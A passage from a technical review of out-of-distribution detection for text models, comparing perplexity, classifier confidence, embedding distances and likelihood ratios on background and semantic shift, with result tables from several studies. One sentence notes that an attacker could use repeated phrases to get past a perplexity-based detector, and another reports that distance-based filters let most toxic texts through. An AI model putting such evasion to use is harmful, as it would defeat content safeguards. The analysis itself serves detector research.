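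Two of the 14 pairs test semantic shift, using the news and DBPedia splits described earlier. The other 12 pairs each combine two datasets for the same task. SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, which covers many kinds of businesses, contain sentiment reviews. SNLI, MNLI and RTE are for natural language inference.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Shift | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, other 36 | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
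| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other 10 | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | background | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| IMDB | Yelp | background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | background | 0.989 | 0.859 |
| Yelp | IMDB | background | 0.866 | 0.618 |
| SNLI | RTE | background | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| SNLI | MNLI | background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
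| RTE | SNLI | background | 0.812 | 0.451 |
| RTE | MNLI | background | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| MNLI | SNLI | background | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| MNLI | RTE | background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Confidence detects unfamiliar text better than perplexity on both semantic-shift pairs, but perplexity does better on 11 of the 12 background-shift pairs. Across those 12 pairs, perplexity averages 0.88 and confidence 0.67.

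The evidence on background shift is fairly strong, and the same authors add to it with 20 further pairs from within MNLI. They used five of its genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations, and paired each as the familiar genre with each of the other four as unfamiliar. Task and labels stay the same throughout, which makes these pairs a cleaner test than most of the 12. Perplexity outperformed confidence on all 20, with AUROCs between 0.606 and 0.927. Confidence stayed close to chance, between 0.453 and 0.592, and the classifier's accuracy usually changed little across genres. Perplexity did worst when the familiar genre was articles from the magazine *Slate*. Perhaps these articles vary so much that a language model trained on them gives few other genres a high perplexity.

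The evidence on semantic shift is much thinner, since it consists of two pairs. On DBPedia, perplexity has the better FAR95 (78.3% compared with 86.3%). Confidence does better than perplexity on both measures only for the news pair. Even there, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the new-class stories would wrongly flag 75.7% of the familiar ones, so confidence is still a poor basis for abstaining.

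RoBERTa and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pre-training data, and only RoBERTa is trained with labels. An advantage for confidence on new classes could therefore come partly from the labels or the encoder rather than from using $p(y\mid x)$ itself.

Some of the background results don't fit the derivation neatly either. If background canceled, confidence would be at chance on all 12 pairs, yet its AUROC reaches 0.859 when the familiar texts are Yelp reviews and the unfamiliar ones are SST-2 snippets. Its two best results on sentiment occur when short snippets are the unfamiliar text. A snippet contains fewer words of praise or blame than a full review, so it gives the classifier less evidence. Length may be unrelated to the label, but it affects how much semantic information a text contains, which violates the assumption of independent features. By contrast, the classifier trained on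 RTE was slightly more confident on SNLI than on its own test data, so the AUROC for that pair is below 0.5.

Baran and colleagues, who tested eight detectors on text classifiers, also found background shift among the hardest cases, along with familiar text whose words had been put in random order. If a classifier relies mostly on which words occur, changing their order should do little to lower its confidence.

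### Changing one shift at a time

Dataset pairs differ in many ways, so Arora and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they increased a single shift step by step.

The background shift experiment used SST-2 snippets with between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text appended. The familiar snippets got text from Wikipedia, and the unfamiliar ones got text from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The part that determines the sentiment label came from the same dataset in both groups. Perplexity separated the groups better as the added text got longer, while confidence changed less. The experiment tests the derivation directly, but the setup is artificial because the review is only a small part of the input when 200 words are added.

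In the semantic shift experiment, the 40 most frequent news categories started as familiar classes and were moved to the unfamiliar side ten at a time. As more classes moved, the AUROC of confidence rose, and it changed more than the AUROC of perplexity. But moving classes also makes the classifier's task easier. With 40 categories, it will often be unsure about familiar stories because many subjects are similar, and this happens less with ten. Part of the improvement may therefore come from higher confidence on familiar stories instead of lower confidence on new ones.

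They repeated one pair of each kind with models about three times as large:

| Pair | Perplexity, small model | Perplexity, large model | Confidence, small model | Confidence, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB and Yelp | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.671 | 0.745 |
| News classes (semantic) | 0.602 | 0.617 | 0.789 | 0.791 |

The larger classifier nearly closed the gap on background shift. Arora and colleagues speculate that it had learned some background features, which a trained network can do even though the ideal classifier ignores them. One pair is too little to establish a trend, but it suggests that the contrast may not be a fixed property of the two scores.

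The slight fall in perplexity's AUROC is less surprising given that a better model of familiar text isn't necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which familiar values follow a Gaussian around 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian around 2, both with variance 1. A model centred at 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, but it assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although values near −2 are almost always familiar. Its AUROC is 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the data very poorly, but it then ranks larger values as more unfamiliar, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. The best ranking depends on the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one, and a model of $p(x)$ estimates only the familiar density.

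### Texts on which both scores fail

Researchers design challenge sets to expose the shortcuts a classifier relies on. Arora and colleagues tested both scores on eight of them. One contains the edited IMDB reviews described earlier, with IMDB itself as the familiar data. The other seven contain inference pairs, with MNLI as the familiar data.

| Challenge set | Change | Shift assigned | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
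|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited reviews | few words changed to flip the sentiment | semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| HANS | sentences from templates, high word overlap but no entailment | background | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | background | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | background | 0.196 | 0.516 |
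| Spelling errors | misspelling in one word of the premise | background | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | background | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| Antonyms | hypothesis repeats the premise with an opposite word | semantic | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| Numerical reasoning | entailment depends on quantities | semantic | 0.275 | 0.758 |

The rule from the dataset pairs no longer holds. Perplexity does better than confidence on only one of the five background-shift sets, although the rule favors it there. Confidence does better on all three semantic-shift sets, but most of its results are not far above chance.

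Confidence fails here because the classifier has learned shortcuts. In ordinary inference data, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise is often entailed by it, so word overlap helps predict the label and is a semantic feature of the training data under the formal definition. HANS keeps the overlap without the entailment, and the classifier predicts the wrong label with high confidence. Similarly, the input at $(6,0)$ in the small example shows strong evidence for a class it doesn't belong to.

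Perplexity's worst results are more surprising, because they are far below chance. An AUROC of 0.045 on the antonym set means that in more than 95% of comparisons, the challenge text had a lower perplexity than a familiar one. Repetition is the likely cause. After a phrase appears once, a language model can easily predict further copies, and these lower the perplexity of the whole text because perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose an inference pair of 20 tokens has an average negative log-probability of 4, which gives a perplexity of about 55. Adding 20 repetitive tokens with an average of 1 lowers the overall average to 2.5 and the perplexity to about 12. The added text is nonsense, but it makes the whole input look more familiar than the training data. As Arora and colleagues point out, an attacker could use repetition to get past such a detector.

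Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, since perplexity detects HANS almost perfectly even though its premises and hypotheses also overlap heavily. Perhaps the unusual templates in HANS outweigh the effect of the repeated words. The sets where perplexity scores between 0.42 and 0.45 have a different explanation. They add only one short phrase or a spelling mistake, which affects perplexity less than the normal variation between texts does.

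A detector could flag unusually low as well as unusually high perplexity, which would probably help a great deal on the antonym set. This is the idea behind typicality, which measures whether a text's probability is normal for the familiar data, rather than whether it is high. In 200 dimensions, for instance, a class's probability density is highest at its centre, yet almost no text lies near there. Li and colleagues consider typicality more relevant than density, but warn that its several definitions can give very different results and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

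Arora and colleagues classify each challenge set as either a background shift or a semantic shift, but their published abstract describes these examples as a different type of unfamiliar data. The abstract's description fits the results better. Knowing whether a shift affects the background or the meaning does little to predict the confidence or likelihood score if the change is tiny or repetitive, or if it exploits a shortcut.

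### Newer and larger language models

The more recent studies below test parts of this contrast, but none compares confidence with likelihood on separate background and semantic pairs, as the 2021 experiments did.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful test of likelihood on new meanings. It uses Llama 2 and Mistral, which have 7 billion parameters or more, about 60 times as many as the small GPT-2. The semantic tests use three collections of requests to digital assistants, in which the unfamiliar requests ask for something outside the known classes. The table compares the AUROC of plain likelihood under the smaller Llama 2 with that of a Mahalanobis detector that uses the class labels.

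| Requests | Likelihood, no labels | Mahalanobis distance, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.982 |

Likelihood can detect new classes, and here it does so much better than GPT-2's perplexity did on news. The difference may be due less to the model than to the texts. In a request of a few words, the words that identify the subject make up a large share of the input, with little background to hide them. A direct comparison with the GPT-2 results is difficult because Zhang and colleagues don't average over tokens, so length can affect the score, and because their notation defines the score with the model *before* fine-tuning. The detector with labels still does better than likelihood on all three sets, most of all on CLINC150, which has 150 known classes.

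Using a larger model did not solve the problem with length. When the familiar data were long messages from 20 Newsgroups and the unfamiliar data were SST-2 snippets, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 under the smaller Llama 2 and 0.009 under the 13-billion-parameter version. Its AUROC reached 0.960 on text-message spam, which Zhang and colleagues note often contains deliberate misspellings. Both results depend on surface features, but only the misspellings happen to help likelihood detect the unfamiliar text.

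Perplexity in newer models still follows wording closely. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a statement is to a language model, and checks the measure on OLMo, a model whose pre-training data are public. A statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its short word sequences occurred in those data. A common fact can therefore look unfamiliar when it is worded in a rare way.

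For confidence, Li and colleagues repeated part of the inference experiment with BART, another pre-trained language model. They fine-tuned it on MNLI and used SNLI as unfamiliar text. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, more than 95% of the SNLI pairs were accepted under every uncertainty score, which is no better than guessing. The scores did almost as badly on QNLI, a set of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, where more than 92% of pairs were accepted. QNLI is a larger change from MNLI than a new genre would be, because the task is different.

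A classifier can be highly confident on a new background and still often be wrong. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tests a classifier that distinguishes human from machine-written text. The classifier was repeatedly trained on all but one domain of a large collection and tested on the remaining one. Its performance fell well below its usual level on each of the ten held-out domains, yet it gave 99.4% of 10,000 test texts a probability of at least 0.95 for one of the two answers. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore have stopped almost none of the errors. These results don't show how well confidence would rank the texts, since familiar ones might score higher still.

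Systems that generate text have no fixed list of labels, so they need a different score from classifiers. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives this as a reason to develop detectors specifically for language models. One candidate is the perplexity of the model's output, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested on summarisation and translation. The summarisation model was trained on one set of news articles and tested on articles from other outlets, forum posts and dialogues. Its output perplexities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped heavily, and the overlap was even greater for translation. Output perplexity is a confidence score rather than a likelihood score, because it is based on $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a summary given the article. A model can therefore assign its summary a high probability however strange the article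 is.

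## Why embedding distance separates domains better than meanings

Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, unlike confidence and likelihood, depend on where an encoder places texts relative to each other. Pre-trained encoders tend to place texts from the same kind of source close together, and the familiar texts for a task usually come from one source. A text from another source therefore falls outside the cluster of familiar embeddings, while a text on a new subject from the same source often falls inside it.

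### Encoders group texts by domain

In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) tested this grouping on 10,000 English sentences, 2,000 each from subtitles, medical documents, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran and software texts. They averaged the token vectors from a model's last layer to get one embedding per sentence. They then clustered the embeddings with a Gaussian mixture model, without using any information about their sources. They scored the clusters by purity, which meant labelling each cluster with its most common source and counting the sentences that matched.

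When Aharoni and Goldberg reduced the embeddings to their main directions of variation and grouped them into five clusters, BERT, an encoder much like RoBERTa, reached a purity of 87.7%. The smaller RoBERTa reached 79.1% and GPT-2 70.3%. Averaged vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached only 53.7%. Without the reduction, BERT still reached 85.7%, but GPT-2 fell to 37.8%. GPT-2's embeddings evidently contained the information about source, but in a form that was harder to recover by clustering.

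Nobody trained these models to recognise sources, but Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Medium Is Not the Message* that such incidental signals are common in pre-training and help a model with its training objective. For example, the word missing from "open the ___" is more likely to be "file" in a software manual and "door" in a subtitle, so a model that recognises the kind of text will guess better.

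The five domains differ in topic as well as style, and the sentences that BERT's clusters misplaced suggest that both matter. A subtitle that mentioned a virus was grouped with the medical texts, probably because of its topic. But more than half of the 597 sentences wrongly placed in the software cluster contained numbers. Of the 372 wrongly placed among the subtitles, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. Numbers and question marks are surface features. The experiment shows that embeddings contain information about a text's source, but not how much of that information is about style.

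### Directions in which familiar texts barely vary

Mahalanobis distance magnifies some of these differences, because it counts a step most heavily where familiar texts vary least. For a single class with mean $\mu$, one can write it as a sum over perpendicular directions $u_1, \ldots, u_d$ in which the familiar embeddings are uncorrelated:

$$\text{MD}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\left(u_j^\top (z-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

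Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the familiar embeddings in direction $u_j$. (*AP-OOD* starts from a similar decomposition to build its own detector.)

Suppose that one direction reflects style, with a variance of 0.01, and another reflects meaning, with a variance of 1. A text in a new style, displaced by 0.5, and a text with a new meaning, displaced by 2, then score

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.01} = 25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2^2}{1} = 4.$$

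The step in meaning is four times as long as the step in style, but it adds less than a sixth as much to the score. With only these two directions and a Gaussian cloud, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts is about 6, so the detector would flag the new style and accept the new meaning.

The variances are invented, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. Reviews from one film website share a format and a register, while the films they discuss vary widely. A new subject therefore moves the embedding along directions in which the familiar subjects already differ.

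The pattern should reverse if the familiar collection mixes styles. If the variance for style were also 1, the same displacement of 0.5 would add only 0.25. In Fan and colleagues' embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French, for example, the direction of greatest variance separated the two languages almost exactly. A detector fitted to both languages would divide by that large variance, so it would probably be much less sensitive to language than a detector fitted to German alone.

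The layer that supplies the embedding also matters. Earlier work found that BERT's lower layers capture mostly surface features and its upper layers more of the meaning. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, found it hard to choose one layer that worked well on every kind of unfamiliar text, so they computed a Mahalanobis distance at each of 12 layers, without class labels, and combined the distances in a weighted sum. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single group, learns the weights from familiar texts alone.

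### What nearest-neighbour distance does differently

Nearest-neighbour distance does not divide by the variance, so a step of a given length counts the same in every direction. The consequences are clearer with a realistic number of dimensions. The smaller RoBERTa's embeddings have 768. Suppose 8 directions carry meaning and have a variance of 1, while the other 760 have a variance of 0.01. The table compares squared distances from the centre of the familiar data, which are easier to calculate than distances to a neighbour but weight the directions in the same way as nearest-neighbour distance does. (It ignores the scaling of embeddings to length 1.)

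| | Mahalanobis | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Average for familiar texts | 768 | 15.6 |
| Standard deviation for familiar texts | 39 | 4 |
| Added by a step of 2 in one meaning direction | 4 | 4 |
| Added by a step of 0.5 in one style direction | 25 | 0.25 |
| Added by a step of 0.5 in 100 style directions | 2,500 | 25 |

The new meaning adds a full standard deviation to the Euclidean distance but only a tenth of one to the Mahalanobis distance, where it is small compared with the combined variation in all 768 directions. A change of source that shifts many style directions at once is easy to detect with either distance, but much easier with Mahalanobis distance.

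A nearest-neighbour score can also detect gaps within the cloud of familiar text. Suppose a class called "crime" contains police reports clustered around −1 in some direction and court reports clustered around 1, with almost nothing in between. A story on a new subject at 0 is at the class centre in that direction, so the direction adds nothing to its Mahalanobis distance, but the nearest familiar story is almost one unit away. If familiar stories filled the gap, the direction would add little to the nearest-neighbour score either.

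### RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues compared these scores on embeddings from the smaller RoBERTa, before fine-tuning and after three kinds of it. The first kind used only cross-entropy on the class labels. The second added three passes of hidden-word prediction on the task's own texts (task-adaptive pre-training) before the cross-entropy training. The third combined cross-entropy with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes texts of different classes apart. Each fine-tuned model was trained for ten passes over the labelled data.

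Eight of the nine test pairs combine different datasets. Multi30K contains image captions, and the CLINC150 texts include only requests outside that dataset's known classes. The table gives FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Pre-trained | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
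| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | 0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory | 0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 | 0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |

The pre-trained embeddings are better on every pair. Nearest-neighbour distance on the same embeddings also reaches 0% on the six pairs where Mahalanobis distance does, and 1.9% when IMDB is the unfamiliar text. How one obtains the embedding matters little. Uppaal and colleagues used the vector at the first position of the text, but averaging over all tokens gave nearly identical results on the 20 Newsgroups pairs.

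The seven 20 Newsgroups pairs are labelled "semantic shift" because the classes are new. But an image caption differs from a discussion-group message in source, length and purpose as well as subject, so a detector that responded only to style could also reach 0%. The near-perfect scores are therefore evidence that pre-trained embeddings separate datasets, not necessarily meanings. The IMDB and SST-2 pair isolates background shift better because both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels.

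For new classes within one source, they split NewsCategory, the HuffPost collection. The familiar side has 17 categories, including politics, crime and religion, and the unfamiliar side has 24, including food, travel and weddings. Similar categories, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", stay on the same side. This is the only pair on which fine-tuning helps:

| Encoder | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 | Nearest-neighbour FPR95 |
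|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.550 | 0.816 | 93.9% | 84.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.877 | 0.925 | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| Task-adaptive | 0.876 | 0.918 | 50.2% | 51.3% |
| Contrastive | 0.877 | 0.925 | 46.7% | 46.5% |

The paper's cross-entropy and contrastive rows are identical, which looks like a copying error. A more detailed table in the appendix lists cross-entropy AUROCs of 0.887 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.924 for nearest-neighbour distance after ten passes, so the conclusion doesn't change. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

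Pre-trained Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing on the new categories. The embeddings alone cannot explain this, because nearest-neighbour distance reaches an AUROC of 0.816 with the same embeddings. On IMDB and SST-2, Mahalanobis distance does better, with an AUROC of 0.996 and an FPR95 of 0.4%, compared with 0.967 and 21.0% for nearest-neighbour distance. This would be expected if dividing by the variance makes changes of style easier to detect than changes of meaning. However, there is only one pair for each kind of change, and Uppaal and colleagues did not test this explanation. Gaps inside the familiar classes could also explain why nearest-neighbour distance does better on the news categories.

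Changing the score does not solve the problem either. With nearest-neighbour distance, the detector still accepts 84.5% of the stories from new categories at the usual threshold.

### How far apart the classes lie

Uppaal and colleagues also measured angles between embeddings. The table gives the average angle between two class centres, and the average angle between a text and the centre of its own class, before fine-tuning and after one pass of fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

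| Dataset | Between centres, before | Text to own centre, before | Between centres, after | Text to own centre, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.5° | 4.3° | 91.0° | 19.6° |
| IMDB | 0.6° | 6.1° | 87.0° | 21.8° |
| NewsCategory | 3.1° | 9.2° | 88.7° | 33.9° |

Before fine-tuning, the centres of the 20 newsgroups lie closer to each other than a typical message lies to its own centre. The classes therefore form a single cloud, and a new class from the same source does not occupy a separate region. After one pass of fine-tuning, the centres are roughly at right angles. The scatter within each class also grows, but it is now small compared with the gaps between classes.

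On the news split, an average unfamiliar story lay 0.14° further from its nearest class centre than an average familiar one before fine-tuning, and 12.2° further after one pass. In the earlier example, fine-tuning would correspond to reducing the variance in meaning within each class relative to the distance between classes. If that variance fell from 1 to 0.1 and the new text was still displaced by 2 from the nearest centre, the displacement's contribution would rise from 4 to 40.

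Embeddings can contain class information even when the angles between them are small. Uppaal and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only a classification layer, which reached about 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 passes, far above chance. The encoder had already been trained further to predict hidden words in the newsgroup texts, but it had never seen their labels. A trained layer can therefore use the directions that distinguish the classes, while a distance that adds up differences in every direction mostly measures differences unrelated to class.

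Their tests with different values of $k$ are consistent with this explanation. Using only the nearest neighbour worked best throughout. With fine-tuned embeddings, performance stayed strong until $k$ reached the size of a newsgroup class, between 400 and 600 messages, and then fell. Beyond that point, even a familiar message's $k$-th neighbour belongs to another class, so the distance between them is similar to the distance measured for an unfamiliar text. Pre-trained embeddings showed no such fall because they don't form separate class clusters.

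More fine-tuning makes semantic shift easier to detect but background shift harder, because training on class labels does little to preserve differences between sources. With cross-entropy, the Mahalanobis AUROC on the news categories rose from 0.550 to 0.829 after one pass and 0.887 after ten. On IMDB and SST-2, it fell from 0.996 to 0.951 and then 0.893. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early as a compromise between classification accuracy and detection.

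Distance still detected both kinds of shift better than confidence did in the fine-tuned encoder. After ten passes of cross-entropy training, confidence had an AUROC of 0.844 on the news categories and 0.781 on IMDB and SST-2, below both distance scores in each case. Confidence may be better than perplexity at detecting new classes, as it was in the 2021 experiments.

### Large decoder models

RoBERTa is small and old by current standards. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated the comparison with LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that predict each token from the ones before it. They used the vector of a text's last token as its embedding. To test new classes within a domain, they used the banking and travel requests in CLINC150 and treated half of the classes in each domain as unfamiliar. The table gives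 results for Mahalanobis distance without fine-tuning.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 65B | FPR95, 7B | FPR95, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | other datasets | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | other datasets | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Half of the banking classes | the other half | 0.896 | 0.951 | 56.8% | 25.5% |
| Half of the travel classes | the other half | 0.895 | 0.959 | 68.0% | 18.2% |

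The pattern still appears in these models, but it is much weaker. The smallest LLaMA already separates datasets almost perfectly, while new classes within a domain remain harder to detect even for the largest. Still, an AUROC of 0.95 is far above RoBERTa's near-chance result on news. Detection does not improve steadily with model size. On banking requests, the AUROC barely changed between 7 and 30 billion parameters, then rose at 65 billion.

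Part of the difference from RoBERTa may come from the texts, because a short banking request contains little besides its subject, while a news story contains much else. When fine-tuned models were compared on the same banking requests, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.958 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 0.821 for the larger version of RoBERTa. RoBERTa tended to mistake questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month", for questions about a bank balance. LLaMA usually got these right but failed on some questions that asked for the "balance" on a bill.

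Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's advantage to the shape of its embedding space. The average cosine similarity between two sentences was about 0.999 in the larger RoBERTa, which means its embeddings point only about 2.5° apart. In the smallest LLaMA the average was between 0.47 and 0.55. This would explain why cosine distance, which uses only the angle, works so well in LLaMA. It explains the results with Mahalanobis distance less convincingly, because that distance subtracts the class mean and rescales every direction. A component that all embeddings share should hardly affect that score, yet RoBERTa is clearly worse on it too, so LLaMA may simply represent the requests better.

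The experiment also doesn't test style separately. Liu and colleagues left out IMDB as unfamiliar text for SST-2 because both are sentiment datasets, but that pair would have come closest to changing only the style. Their results compare text that changes both domain and subject with text that changes only the subject.

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) extended the range of models to Llama 3, Mistral and OpenAI's embedding models. They found that embedding quality strongly affects detection, while elaborate neural detectors do no better than simple ones such as nearest-neighbour distance. This supports the view that better encoders make better distance scores. But their example anomalies, spam among emails and abuse among film reviews, usually differ from normal texts in both content and style, so improvements on such data may reflect better recognition of either.

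### Modern sentence encoders

Fan and colleagues tested whether a text's source affects the embeddings of ten encoders trained to place texts with similar meanings together. They used newspaper articles, summaries of bills in the US Congress, and presidential executive orders, all labelled with the same 21 policy topics. They sorted the embeddings into 21 clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the topics, then removed the source information from the embeddings and clustered them again. The removal method makes the smallest linear change after which no linear classifier can predict the source better than by always guessing the most common one.

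| Encoder | Topic purity before | Topic purity after |
|---|---|---|
| GIST-small | 0.330 | 0.483 |
| MPNet | 0.334 | 0.481 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.249 | 0.411 |
| MXB-large | 0.299 | 0.410 |
| E5-large | 0.211 | 0.297 |

All ten encoders improved, and they also improved when Fan and colleagues combined only two of the three sources. The larger versions of GIST and E5 were initially no better than the small ones. The effect can be large when the sources are in different languages. In one multilingual search task, removing language information raised the share of documents whose counterpart came first in the results from 18% to 83%.

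Contrastive training may explain why the embeddings still reflect a text's source. In this training, the encoder learns to match each text with a related one among the other texts in a batch. Fan and colleagues note that a batch often comes from a single source. Every candidate then shares that source, so encoding it neither helps the encoder find the right match nor incurs a penalty. Texts from different sources can end up in separate regions of the embedding space, especially if the training data contain few related pairs from different sources.

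These clustering and search experiments show that the source affects distances, but they do not measure how well a detector would perform. In the three-source test, purity stays below 0.5 even after the removal, so the source is only part of what obscures the topics. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) cites another example, in which neural search systems favour machine-written text over comparable human-written text, and embeddings contain directions associated with that difference.

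A recent test suggests that the choice of score still matters too. *Trust The Typical* (2026) fitted both distances only to familiar data, then applied them to the same text embeddings to detect harmful content. On the toxicity benchmarks, nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.84, and Mahalanobis distance between 0.62 and 0.73. Nearest-neighbour distance also did better on RoBERTa's news categories. Neither distance would work as a filter here, because both accepted more than 80% of the toxic texts at the usual threshold. On most of the other benchmarks, both had AUROCs below 0.5, which means that they ranked the harmful texts as more familiar than the familiar ones.

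## Subtracting what all the texts have in common

Likelihood and embedding distance both depend on how unusual a text's style is as well as how unusual its meaning is, and style often has the larger effect. One remedy is to compute a second score that mostly reflects style and subtract it from the original score. This doesn't change the classifier, and most versions need no class labels.

### The likelihood ratio

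Ren and colleagues developed the method for bacterial genomes, where the share of G and C letters distorted the likelihood. They train one generative model, $\theta$, on the familiar sequences and a second, the background model $\theta_0$, on corrupted copies of them. To corrupt a sequence, they replace each letter with a different random one at a fixed rate, usually between 10% and 20%. The aim is to destroy the patterns specific to the familiar data while keeping overall statistics such as letter frequencies. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and a low value counts as unfamiliar:

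$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

If the background part $x_B$ and the semantic part $x_S$ of an input are independent, each log-probability is a sum of two terms, and the score becomes

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \big[\log p_{\theta}(x_B) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\big] + \big[\log p_{\theta}(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)\big].$$

The first bracket is zero if both models give the background the same probability. The second bracket is useful only if the background model has not learned the semantic patterns; otherwise it would also be close to zero. The method therefore assumes independence, a background that both models capture equally well, and a background model that has learned little about meaning.

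An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the familiar data are news stories about politics, and three models give each word the log-probabilities below. The last column, which is used later, is for a model trained on a broad collection of web pages.

| Kind of word | Familiar-data model | Noise-trained model | Web model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary news style ("said", "would") | −2 | −2 | −2.5 |
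| tweet style ("omg", "gonna") | −8 | −8 | −4 |
| known topic ("minister", "budget") | −4 | −6 | −6 |
| new topic ("archaeologist", "tomb") | −7 | −7 | −6 |

Each sentence below has four style words and three topic words.

| Sentence | Log-probability | Minus noise-trained model | Minus web model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister said the budget would pass | −20 | 6 | 8 |
| The archaeologist said the tomb would collapse | −29 | 0 | −1 |
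| omg minister gonna pass budget lol tbh | −44 | 6 | −10 |

Plain likelihood ranks the tweet as by far the most unfamiliar. Subtracting the noise-trained model's score gives the tweet the same score as the ordinary political sentence, and only the archaeology sentence stands out. A detector of new topics should behave this way, but the ratio can no longer detect the change of style.

Real models' scores for the style words will not match so closely, because noise in the preceding words makes even "the" harder to predict. If the noise-trained model gave each style word a log-probability of −2.3 instead of −2, each would add 0.3 to the ratio. Twenty of them would add 6, equal to the gap between the known and the new topic, so a long story on a new topic could look as familiar as a short political one.

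The correction worked very well on images. With pictures of clothing as familiar data and handwritten digits as unfamiliar data, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.091, because the digits contain more black pixels and black pixels are easy to predict. The ratio reached 0.996. On genomes the improvement was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues used other unfamiliar data to choose the noise rate (for the genomes, bacterial classes discovered before the ones in the test). An engineer without such data must simulate them, so the method partly loses the advantage of needing only familiar examples.

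### Requests to a digital assistant

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, extended the method to text and built a test set for it, ROSTD (Real Out-of-Domain Sentences From Task-oriented Dialog). The familiar part is an existing collection of about 43,000 English requests to an assistant, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. For the unfamiliar part, annotators looked at examples of every known class and then had to write grammatical, sensible sentences that belonged to none of them. Two other annotators checked each sentence, a third settled disagreements, and about 4,590 sentences remained.

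Most earlier test sets of this kind held out some classes of an existing dataset, so the unfamiliar requests came from the same source as the familiar ones. ROSTD is closer to what users might really type, but it tests new meanings together with some change of style. Different people wrote the unfamiliar sentences for a different purpose, and some are statements ("all Star Wars movie are great") instead of requests.

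Gangal and colleagues used small recurrent language models and replaced half of the words in the background model's training text. They drew replacements from the whole vocabulary with equal probability (uniform), in proportion to each word's frequency (unigram), or in proportion to the square root of its frequency (uniroot). The comparison uses SNIPS, with whole classes held out. The table gives the error rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar sentences, and lower is better.

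| Score | ROSTD AUROC | ROSTD error | SNIPS AUROC | SNIPS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.954 | 18.9% | 0.817 | 54.6% |
| Ratio, uniform noise | 0.947 | 36.7% | 0.900 | 44.6% |
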